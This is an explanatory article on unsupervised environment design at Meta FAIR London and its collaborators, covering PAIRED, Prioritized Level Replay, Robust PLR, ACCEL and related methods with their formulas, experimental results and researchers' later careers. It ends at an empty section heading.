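# Open-endedness and unsupervised environment design at Meta FAIR London

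## The researchers and the problem of choosing training environments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents trained this way play Go, chess and StarCraft very well. But as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) noted in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, they often fail in environments that differ only slightly from the ones they trained in. An agent trained on a dozen mazes may learn those twelve routes without learning how to solve a new maze. Training on many varied environments helps, but somebody has to choose them, and nobody can list every arrangement of objects that a robot will meet in a real warehouse.

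Between about 2020 and 2022, a group at the London office of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a lab of the company now named Meta, worked on algorithms that choose training environments. Their collaborators were at University College London (UCL), Oxford and Berkeley. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), at Berkeley and Google, introduced the general approach, called unsupervised environment design (UED), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The London group's best-known algorithms are Prioritized Level Replay, which brings back past environments that an agent can still learn from, and ACCEL, which makes small edits to them.

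### Training a student in mazes

Most of this research uses mazes on a small grid. The agent starts on one square and has to find a goal on another, and it sees only the few squares near it. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has seen into its next move. In practice the policy is a neural network, which starts out random and changes with training. The *return* is the reward that the agent collects over one attempt, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent receives reward $r_t$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on a maze $\theta$ is

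$$V^{\theta}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Many agents also learn a *value estimate*, a running prediction of the return they will still collect from their current position. When an agent enters what it has learned to recognise as a dead end, the estimate should drop. The estimate is often wrong early in training, and the size of the error roughly indicates how much the agent has left to learn in that maze.

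A *level* is one fully specified version of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal in place, or a single track in a driving game. The agent in training is the *student*, and whatever process chooses its training levels is the *teacher*. Researchers usually test the student by *zero-shot transfer*, in which it attempts kinds of levels it never saw in training, with no further learning allowed.

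The simplest teacher is *domain randomisation*, which draws every level at random from a fixed distribution. For mazes, this means scattering the start, the goal and the wall blocks over the grid. It has worked, for instance, in OpenAI's experiments with a robot hand, and it remains the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat. Dennis and colleagues identified two weaknesses. Randomly placed blocks almost never line up into corridors, so the student rarely meets anything like a real maze. Also, because the distribution never changes, a student that has improved still spends much of its time on levels it can already solve.

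In UED the developer supplies an environment with some features left open, the free parameters $\theta$. In the maze these are the positions of the start, the goal and the blocks. In a robot simulation they could be extra forces on the joints, which may change from one moment to the next. Filling in the parameters gives a level. Formally, a teacher is a function

$$\Lambda: \Pi \rightarrow \Delta(\Theta^{T})$$

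where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, $\Theta^{T}$ is the set of possible parameter settings over the $T$ steps of an attempt, and $\Delta$ denotes probability distributions over that set. So the teacher takes in the student's current policy and gives out a distribution of levels. The student trains on levels from it, its policy changes, and the teacher produces a new distribution. Domain randomisation fits the definition too, as the case where the teacher ignores the policy altogether.

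"Unsupervised" here means that no person picks the levels, but a person still picks the parameters. If a maze generator has no parameter for doors, it will never produce a locked door, however good the teacher is. Dennis and colleagues also thought that UED might be unnecessary in settings such as games, where the designer has an accurate model of the test conditions or can easily list the important cases.

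### Why regret works better than low scores

If the aim is to challenge the student, one natural teacher looks for the levels where the student scores worst. The trouble is that the surest way to a low score is a level that nobody can solve. Regret avoids this by comparing the student with what was possible:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}} V^{\theta}(\pi^{*}) - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

The first term is the best return that any policy could achieve on the level, and the second is the return that the student gets. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1, failing pays 0, and there is no discount, so that the expected return is simply the success rate. Take three mazes:

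| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable: a wall surrounds the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A teacher that picks the maze where the student scores lowest will choose an unsolvable one, where every policy scores 0 and the student has nothing to learn. A teacher that maximises regret, the gap between the best possible score and the student's score, will choose a maze that is hard but solvable, because an unsolvable maze has zero regret.

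The failure also occurred in experiments. Dennis and colleagues trained worst-score teachers that built mazes with unreachable goals. In another test, the teacher applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers first limited those forces to a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit in stages over 300 rounds of training. Once the teacher reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

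Regret can also serve to judge the finished student. A *minimax regret policy* is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)$$

The idea comes from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed it as a rule for choosing when one cannot assign probabilities to the possible situations. Dennis and colleagues matched the rival teachers to older decision rules. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. The worst-score teacher corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome.

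The rules can select different policies. For example, there might be 1,000 solvable mazes in which a success earns a return between 0.9 and 1, depending on speed, and only two policies to choose from. A careful policy solves every maze slowly and gets 0.9 each time. A hasty policy gets 1 on 999 mazes and 0 on the last. The hasty policy has the higher average, 0.999 against 0.9, so domain randomisation favours it. But its largest regret is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the careful policy, so minimax regret selects the careful policy. If one unsolvable maze is added, the worst return of both policies is 0, and Wald's rule no longer favours either.

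Dennis and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the spread of returns within each group is smaller than the gap between the groups, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then a minimax regret policy also succeeds on all those levels. This is because failing on a solvable level gives a regret at least as large as the gap, while a policy that never does so has a regret no larger than the spread within one group.

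In the example, the careful policy gives up a tenth of the return on 999 mazes to be safe on one. That is a poor trade if that maze never comes up, but it looks much better for a system that has to cope with conditions its designers did not foresee.

### PAIRED and its teacher

The formula for regret contains a number that nobody usually has, the best possible return on a level. Finding it would mean solving the level first. Dennis and colleagues put a second student in its place. Their algorithm, PAIRED (short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three networks together: a teacher, a *protagonist*, which is the student that the developer cares about, and an *antagonist*, which is there for comparison. The estimate of regret is the gap between the two students:

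$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^{P}, \pi^{A}) = V^{\theta}(\pi^{A}) - V^{\theta}(\pi^{P})$$

In each round the teacher builds a maze by placing the start, then the goal, then blocks one at a time. Both students attempt the maze several times. To reduce noise, the algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. The teacher and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. The teacher gets no reward for a maze that neither student can solve.

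PAIRED can produce a sequence of lessons without anyone planning one. If faster solutions receive more reward, the antagonist scores higher on easier mazes, so the teacher's reward is greatest for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the teacher has to find a harder one. In the experiments, the solvable paths in PAIRED's mazes grew longer over training, which did not happen with domain randomisation or worst-score teachers.

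Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on mazes that a person had designed, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED's students reached the goal in 40% of trials, against 10% for students of a worst-score teacher and none for domain randomisation. On the Maze level, PAIRED's students succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. These results are good evidence that PAIRED beat the alternatives on hard levels, but its students still failed most trials on both mazes, so they are weaker evidence that the problem was close to solved. The choice of teacher mattered much less on test levels that only had a different number of scattered blocks.

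PAIRED also came with a guarantee about *Nash equilibria*, states in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the three networks reach such an equilibrium, and the teacher and antagonist are jointly playing their best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as a single opponent in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the payoff is regret. In equilibrium, the protagonist therefore minimizes the largest regret this opponent can inflict. If the teacher and antagonist do not coordinate in this way, Dennis and colleagues could show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is bad at mazes.

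A bigger limitation is that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that learning with several agents may not converge, and Jiang and colleagues described two ways PAIRED's teacher goes wrong in practice. It adapts slowly to the changing students because it learns only through gradual adjustments to its own network. It also overexploits the difference between the two students. In a car-racing game, the teacher often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Such tracks score well on the estimate but teach the protagonist little.

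The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the antagonist succeeds on the hard maze of the table 25% of the time and the protagonist 20%. The estimated regret is then 0.05, although the true regret is 0.8, so the teacher gets almost no reward for choosing the maze on which the protagonist could improve most. Members of the group were still working on this kind of teacher in 2023, when Ishita Mediratta, Minqi Jiang, Michael Dennis and others published *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (listed on dblp).

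### Who worked where

The collaboration spanned FAIR, UCL, Oxford and Berkeley, as the affiliations on the 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues show. Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel each listed both UCL and FAIR. Jakob Foerster was at FAIR and Jack Parker-Holder at Oxford, though both moved between Oxford and Meta in these years. Dennis was at Berkeley. Jiang was a doctoral student under Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, according to Imbue's interview with him, *Minqi Jiang, UCL* (2022). Rocktäschel managed the reinforcement learning team at FAIR London, according to his London Tech Week biography, *Tim Rocktaschel*.

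The group then scattered. By November 2022 Grefenstette was at Cohere, a company that builds language models. By June 2024 Rocktäschel, Parker-Holder and Dennis were all at Google DeepMind, where Rocktäschel led a team on open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new things to learn. Grefenstette later joined DeepMind too, and his Bluesky biography lists him as a director of research there. Roberta Raileanu, another former Meta researcher, says she leads DeepMind's open-endedness team.

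Jiang was at Meta Superintelligence Labs in September 2025, according to the affiliation listed on *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, 2025). That paper extends the idea of training on the most informative tasks to language models.

Rocktäschel left DeepMind and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves itself. The company was about four months old in April 2026 (Pratty, *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, 2026) and launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding (The Next Web, *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI*, 2026). Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, leads it, and the other co-founders include Yuandong Tian, a former research director at FAIR. Rocktäschel has kept his chair at UCL. He is also on the leadership team of the British Open-ended Learning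 and Discovery Lab, whose members include staff from the University of Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. Foerster leads the lab, which has £30 million in government funding (Ntumba, *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*).

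## Replaying the levels that teach most

PAIRED's teacher has to learn how to build useful levels, whereas Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws levels at random, estimates how much the student could still learn from each one, and replays the most promising. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed the method for games and simulators that build each level from a number, such as a random seed. The same number always produces the same level, so PLR can replay a level without controlling the generator or knowing how hard the level is.

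### How PLR picks the next level

Each training episode, meaning one attempt at one level, has four steps:

1. PLR decides at random whether the student will play a new level from the generator or a stored one from the level buffer.
2. The student plays the level and learns from the attempt.
3. PLR scores the level, using the student's prediction errors during the attempt.
4. PLR saves the score in the buffer, along with the number of the episode.

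With a fixed set of training levels, the chance of a replay equals the share of the set that the student has already seen, so replays become more common as training continues. If the generator can produce unlimited levels, PLR stores a fixed number of them in a buffer. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level that PLR is least likely to replay, but only if the new level has a higher score.

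The score starts from the student's value estimate, $V$. After each step, PLR compares the old estimate with the reward that followed plus the estimate from the new position $s_{t+1}$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step went better than expected. The method then adds up these errors from step $t$ to the end of the attempt, with less weight on later ones. The sum is the *generalised advantage estimate*, which many reinforcement learning algorithms already compute:

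$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. The level's score is the average size of this estimate over the attempt:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}|A_t|$$

Because the score uses absolute values, results better and worse than the student expected count equally. In the training algorithm that Jiang and colleagues used, the advantage estimate is also the gap between the value estimate and its training target, so the score is the average size of the student's value-prediction errors.

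This error should be largest on levels at the edge of the student's ability. Suppose the student gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and makes one accurate prediction of its average reward at the start. On a level it solves half the time, it predicts 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 on every attempt. On a level it solves 95% of the time, it predicts 0.95 and its average error is 0.095. On a level it never solves, it predicts 0 and has no error. Learning widens the difference because the student's results keep changing on levels it is starting to master, and its predictions lag behind.

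A level that is far too hard therefore gets a low score, and it should keep that score until the student picks up useful skills elsewhere. But PLR only updates a score when the student plays the level again, so old scores describe a student that no longer exists. To deal with this, PLR mixes two probability distributions. One favours levels with high scores, and the other favours levels that the student has not played for a long time:

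$$P_S(i) = \frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}, \qquad P_C(i) = \frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The *temperature* $\beta$ controls how strongly the ranking matters, with lower values favouring the top levels more. The current episode is number $c$, and the student last played level $i$ in episode $C_i$, so $c - C_i$ is the level's *staleness*. The coefficient $\rho$ sets how much staleness counts. With three levels, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the probabilities are:

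| Level | Rank | Staleness (episodes) | $P_S$ | $P_C$ | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.071 | 0.498 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.274 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 0.182 | 0.643 | 0.228 |

Staleness raises level C's chance of replay from 18% to 23%, even though C has the lowest score. In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used a much lower temperature, $\beta = 0.1$, which raises $1/\text{rank}$ to the tenth power. At that temperature, level A in the example would have a 90.6% chance of replay, and nearly all of the chance for levels B and C would come from staleness. This may be why the mixture was essential. In their tests, ranking by score alone and sampling by staleness alone were both considerably worse than picking training levels uniformly at random.

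Researchers still use the replay rule with other scores. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ranking and a staleness mechanism but scores each level by how much a training update on it changes the student's network.

### Tests on video games and grid worlds

The main test used the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 simple video games that generate their own levels. For each game, Jiang and colleagues trained students on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested them on levels they had not seen. The baseline used the same learning algorithm but picked training levels uniformly at random. PLR produced statistically significant gains in test return on 10 games. Test return rose by about 28% on average across all 16, with each game measured against its own baseline.

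That matched the best earlier method, UCB-DrAC, which Roberta Raileanu and others had developed. UCB-DrAC alters the images the student sees during training so that the student relies less on visual details. Since PLR changes only the order of the levels, the two methods are easy to combine, and together they raised the average by 76%.

These averages depend heavily on a few games. In the published figures for each game, BigFish alone accounts for about 12 of PLR's 28 percentage points, and the median game improved by about 9%. BigFish and Dodgeball together account for roughly 50 of the 76 points in the combined result. But Dodgeball also shows how well the methods can work together, with scores of 1.7 for the baseline, 1.8 for PLR, 5.1 for UCB-DrAC and 10.3 for the combination.

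Jiang and colleagues had also chosen $\beta$ and $\rho$ by comparing test returns on these same games, which probably inflates the result a little. A harder version of the benchmark, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps, is a better check because they did not retune the settings for it. PLR's average gain there was 35%, and the combination's was 83%.

"Prioritized Level Replay" tested whether PLR moves from easy levels to hard ones in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds whose levels can be ranked by difficulty. In one environment, the student crosses one to four rooms. In another, it has to unlock a door, and on harder levels a box hides the key or a ball blocks the way. PLR had no access to the difficulty rankings, but its replay probabilities shifted from easier to harder levels over training.

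In the hardest environment, PLR took about 4,000 updates to start ordering the levels usefully. Even so, students trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on test levels than students trained on levels drawn uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion. The experiments support the idea that prediction error tracks which levels are at the edge of a student's ability, although they included only three or four training runs per environment.

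### From prediction error to regret

PLR worked well, but its inventors had no theory of what kind of student it would produce. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues supplied one by connecting PLR to minimax regret, and they changed the algorithm as a result.

They began with the score, because prediction error differs from regret. If a coin flip decides whether the student gets 1 or 0 on a level, the student has nothing to learn there and its regret is zero, but its prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time. The two measures can also rank ordinary levels differently. Suppose the student solves one solvable maze 20% of the time and another half the time. Its regret is higher on the first maze, at 0.8 against 0.5, but its average prediction error is lower, at 0.32 against 0.5.

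Jiang and colleagues proposed two scores that come closer to regret. *Positive value loss* keeps the advantage estimate $A_t$ but counts only the cases where the student did better than it had predicted:

$$S_{\text{PVL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t,\ 0)$$

The reasoning is that if the student sometimes beats its own prediction, a better return must be possible. The weakness of this score is that it still depends on what the current policy happens to achieve. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, instead compares the student's predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return it has ever achieved on the level:

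$$S_{\text{MaxMC}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

If the student has solved the 20% maze at least once, $R_{\max} = 1$. With an accurate prediction of 0.2 at the start, MaxMC gives a score of 0.8 there, which is the true regret. If the student has never solved a maze, $R_{\max}$ is 0, and the score is about 0 even if the maze is solvable and the true regret is 1. Both scores still overrate the coin-flip level, because lucky attempts look like room for improvement. Later researchers tested how closely these estimates follow regret and got mixed results.

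### Two teachers and one student

The theory treats PLR as a game between a student and two teachers, a setup that Jiang and colleagues called *dual curriculum design*. The *generator* produces new levels, and the *curator* chooses which past levels to replay. PLR combines a random generator with a curator that selects levels with high regret. Domain randomisation uses only the random generator, and PAIRED uses only a generator that maximises regret.

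Let $p$ be the probability that the curator chooses the student's next level, so that the random generator chooses it with probability $1-p$. If the student learns from every level it plays, it is trying to maximise

$$p\,V^{\theta_1}(\pi) + (1-p)\,V^{\theta_2}(\pi)$$

where $\theta_1$ stands for the curator's levels and $\theta_2$ for the generator's. Suppose also that every return lies between $B^-$ and $B^+$. Jiang and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the student's largest regret on any level is within

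$$2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

of the smallest that any policy could achieve. The proof works by replacing the generator's levels with the curator's. That changes any policy's average return by at most $(1-p)(B^+ - B^-)$. So the policy that is best on the mixture can fall short of the best policy on the curator's levels by at most twice that amount. At equilibrium the curator is already choosing the levels where the student's regret is largest, so the same limit applies to the student's worst-case regret.

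With returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 when $p = 0.95$. The main PLR experiments on mazes and racing tracks use $p = 0.5$, which gives a bound of 1. Regret cannot exceed 1 with returns in this range, so the bound adds no information at that setting.

Random levels can also do real harm, as an example from the same paper shows. Imagine two special levels, X and Y, and a very large number of ordinary ones. For $p = 0.5$, the example allows these returns:

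| Policy | Level X | Level Y | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| X specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X generalist | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Y generalist | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

A student that flips a coin between the two specialists has a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible, compared with 0.74 if it flips a coin between the generalists. But when the curator picks X or Y half the time and the generator picks ordinary levels the other half, the average return is 0.25 for the specialists and 0.26 for the generalists. The student therefore ends up using the generalists, which adds 0.01 to its average return but gives it much more regret on X and Y.

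The remedy is to stop the student from learning on random levels. In *Robust PLR*, the student still plays each new level so that the curator can score it, but only replayed levels update its policy. For learning purposes, $p$ is now 1 and the bound shrinks to zero, so at equilibrium the student has a minimax regret policy. Jiang and colleagues called this change counterintuitive because the student is supposed to become more robust by learning from less data.

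They applied the same idea to PAIRED, replacing the random generator with PAIRED's teacher and giving each of the two students its own replay buffer. This combination, REPAIRED, has the same guarantee at equilibrium.

### Results on mazes and racing tracks

In the maze experiments, the generator could place up to 25 blocks, and each student trained for 250 million steps. Jiang and colleagues tested the students on eight kinds of larger or more structured mazes, with ten training runs per method. In the racing experiments, the generator drew closed tracks through 12 random points. After 5 million training steps, the students drove on 20 copies of official Formula 1 circuits, which are too intricate to draw with 12 points. A full lap earns a reward of a little under 1,000.

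| Method | Mazes: mean success rate | Formula 1: mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Both versions of PLR beat PAIRED's published maze results well before 250 million training steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. Students trained with Robust PLR learned to roughly follow the wall, a standard way to get through a maze. They solved the Maze level 60% of the time, while students trained with domain randomisation or PAIRED almost never did. Generating mazes at random and filtering them well therefore worked better than training a teacher to build them. It also took less computing time than PAIRED, about 100 hours per run compared with 160, though domain randomisation took only 40.

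The racing results are the strongest evidence for the no-update rule. PLR and Robust PLR used the same score in each domain, MaxMC for mazes and positive value loss for racing, so the main difference between them was whether the student learned from random levels. On the Formula 1 tracks, Robust PLR did better by a highly significant margin with half as many gradient updates. Its average of 534 also beat the 477 of AttentionAgent, an earlier racing program that had trained on more than 400 times as many steps, although that comparison uses a single AttentionAgent run. In the mazes, Robust PLR's advantage over PLR was statistically significant only when both had made the same number of updates, which required training Robust PLR for 500 million steps.

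How much replay helps also depends on the generator. When Jiang and colleagues allowed 50 blocks instead of 25, random mazes were complicated enough by themselves that domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly all the test mazes after about 500 million steps. PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation, which weakens the original case for it, because Dennis and colleagues had allowed PAIRED's teacher 50 blocks and their random baseline only 25.

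Later work is less clear about whether the no-update rule helps. *Craftax* (2024), which introduced a fast benchmark for this kind of research, says the rule helps only in some domains. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) says that methods which select levels by score tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered random levels. Training on random levels may therefore help the student learn in practice, even though it weakens the guarantee.

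Simpler methods can also compete. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots to walk over rough terrain. On fairly easy random terrain, Robust PLR had a higher average success rate than domain randomisation on four of the five robots, but training on terrain at a tenth of full difficulty did better still on those four. On the robot Barkour, for example, the success rates were 21% for domain randomisation, 34% for Robust PLR and 60% for easy terrain. Robust PLR compared better on unfamiliar terrain such as stairs and trenches, where it roughly matched easy training on three robots and had a higher average on the other two. So part of PLR's advantage over random levels may come from avoiding levels that are too hard, which a person can sometimes do by lowering the difficulty.

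Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the curator can only replay levels the generator has produced, and that random search may fail in larger environments where useful levels are rare. Their theorem describes the student at a Nash equilibrium, but they had no proof that training reaches one. Monette and colleagues later proved convergence for a different algorithm, which learns how often to sample each level from a fixed set. The algorithm converges to a weaker kind of equilibrium, where small adjustments no longer help either side. The version they used in experiments dropped some of the proof's assumptions because it performed better without them. They noted that PLR and Robust PLR still have no convergence guarantee.

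## Editing levels, and how far regret can be trusted

Random search can miss useful levels, so Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues proposed making small changes to levels that have already proved useful (*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, 2022). Their algorithm, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), keeps PLR's buffer and adds this editing step.

### How a maze grows out of an empty room

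In the maze experiments, ACCEL works as follows:

1. Four times out of five, ACCEL replays a level from the buffer and the student trains on it. Otherwise it takes a new level from the generator and only scores it.
2. After a replay, ACCEL makes five random edits to the level. Each edit adds a block, removes one or moves the goal.
3. The student plays the edited level without learning from it. ACCEL scores the attempt by positive value loss, which measures how far the student beats its own predictions.
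4. If the score is high enough, the edited level joins the buffer, where ACCEL can later replay it and edit it again.

The generator produces only empty rooms, so all the walls come from edits. Suppose that success pays 1, failure pays 0, and the student makes one accurate prediction at the start. If it succeeds with probability $p$, it predicts $p$. A success then beats the prediction by $1-p$ and a failure counts as zero, so the average score is $p(1-p)$. One maze might develop like this, with success rates invented for the example:

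| Version | Success rate when scored | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 50% | 0.25 | Kept |
| A few blocks stand between start and goal | 40% | 0.24 | Kept |
| The blocks form a wall with one gap | 30% | 0.21 | Kept |
| A block fills the gap | 0% | 0 | Discarded |

Once the student solves the empty room 98% of the time, the room's score is about 0.02 and harder levels replace it in the buffer.

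Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits. They tested four snapshots of the student, saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. All four could solve the 27th generation, but only the last two did well on the 63rd.

The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. The last row of the table shows an exception, where a single block makes a high-regret maze unsolvable and reduces its regret to zero. ACCEL can tolerate some such exceptions because it scores every edited level before the student trains on it. But if most small edits changed regret this sharply, editing would be little better than drawing levels at random. ACCEL also keeps Robust PLR's guarantee at equilibrium, because the student learns only from replayed levels.

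### Larger mazes and rougher ground

Students trained with ACCEL on 15×15 mazes succeeded in an average of 90% of attempts on 12 unfamiliar kinds of maze, compared with 71% for Robust PLR and 62% for domain randomisation. On 51×51 mazes, Parker-Holder and colleagues reported 53% for ACCEL and 25% for Robust PLR, while the other methods failed. At 101×101, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8% and Robust PLR's to 4%.

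The gain seems to come from editing. In a shorter experiment, replacing the edited levels with the same number of extra random ones reduced average success from 79% to 58%. The 53% figure is less certain because it comes from only five training runs. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with ten runs of ACCEL, using 16 parallel workers to collect experience instead of 32, and got 20%, plus or minus 25 percentage points.

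The other main test used BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. ACCEL reached close to 75% of the optimal return across the test terrains, almost three times Robust PLR's result. The advantage looks smaller when the basic terrain, which both methods had mastered, is included, with a plain average return of 203 for ACCEL and 103 for Robust PLR.

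Much of that advantage came from starting with easy terrain. ACCEL averaged 141 when it edited ordinary random terrain instead. But in the mazes, it did about equally well whether it started from empty rooms or random mazes.

### One generalist or many specialists

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) is an important precedent for evolving levels alongside the agents that solve them. POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses for the same walking robot and trains a separate agent on each. When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can make altered copies of the course. It keeps a copy only if the agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are far too hard or too easy, and it favours copies that differ most from earlier courses.

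POET also tests each agent on the other courses. An agent that does better than a course's current agent replaces it. These transfers help agents escape bad habits. On three of POET's hardest single-obstacle courses, agents trained from scratch with the same learning method never scored above 40, because they learned to stand still in front of the obstacles. POET's agents scored above 230 on all three.

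ACCEL trains one student for all levels, and it needs neither the hand-picked score range nor the preference for unusual courses. It also needs much less experience, although Parker-Holder and colleagues give its share of POET's training steps as under 0.05% in one place and under 0.5% in another. The settings that Wang and colleagues published show which is right. A full POET run had 25,200 rounds, 20 courses, 512 trial versions of each agent per round and up to 2,000 steps per trial:

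$$25{,}200 \times 20 \times 512 \times 2{,}000 \approx 516 \text{ billion steps}$$

ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps, about 0.4% of the steps in one POET run, so "under 0.5%" is correct. Its share of all three POET runs combined is about 0.13%.

For a closer comparison, Parker-Holder and colleagues used POET's own definition of an extremely challenging course, which sets minimum values for stump height, gap width and roughness. On random courses that met this definition, ACCEL's students succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for Robust PLR. On six courses from POET's published results, ACCEL's students had average success rates ranging from 0% to 12%.

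The last test was harder for ACCEL than for POET, because each POET agent had solved one fixed version of its course, while ACCEL's students faced a new random version at every attempt. The researchers also did not run POET themselves, because of the cost. The results show that ACCEL can train a fairly versatile walker with far less experience, but not that it can match POET's specialists on the hardest courses.

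### What the scores really measure

In the example of the growing maze, positive value loss worked well because the student predicted its own chances accurately. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) studied a real student in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates using laser distance readings. They took a student trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it nearly always failed to those it nearly always solved. They then compared each level's score with the student's success rate on that level.

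MaxMC, which compares the student's predictions with its best past result, tended to be slightly higher on levels the student already solved. Positive value loss was somewhat better at picking out levels the student solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student predicts badly because it sees so little of its surroundings. They conclude that the usual scores track success rate instead of regret. That is a strong conclusion from a slight correlation for one student in one environment, but the experiment does show the scores can be unreliable.

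Their alternative, the *learnability score*, uses the success rate directly:

$$\text{Learnability} = p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the student succeeds and has something to learn from, and $1-p$ is how much it could still improve. The formula is the same as in the maze example, so learnability is what positive value loss would measure if the student's prediction were perfect. For solvable levels, it compares with regret as follows:

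| Student's record on the level | $p$ | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures differ most on solvable levels that the student always fails. Regret is highest on these levels, but learnability is zero because the student has no successes to learn from.

Rutherford and colleagues built a simple algorithm, Sampling For Learnability, around this score. By default, the student first plays 5,000 random levels, and the algorithm stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this store and half are new random levels. Then the process repeats.

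To test robustness, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and retested each student on the ones where it did worst. In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, but students trained with Sampling For Learnability did better on their worst levels. The method also beat PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels in ordinary grid mazes. In JaxNav with several robots, Sampling For Learnability clearly did better than domain randomisation, but the older methods did not.

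Another of their experiments suggests that regret itself was a sound target. They ran the same algorithm with a nearly exact measure of regret, $1-p$, on levels they knew to be solvable, and it did as well as with the learnability score. When they allowed unsolvable levels, it did badly because it kept choosing them.

The learnability score only applies where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and measuring the success rate takes many extra attempts. A fast simulator can run these quickly, but they could take much longer elsewhere.

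Other researchers have combined the score with a different way of making levels. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) argue that ACCEL's assumption of a smooth design space is too restrictive for complicated worlds. They instead have a language model read a description of an existing level and the student's results, then write a new level as program code. In Craftax, a survival game with many stages, this raised the average return by 17% over the strongest alternative. The students also won some late-game fights that students of earlier methods never won.

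### Better estimates for harder levels

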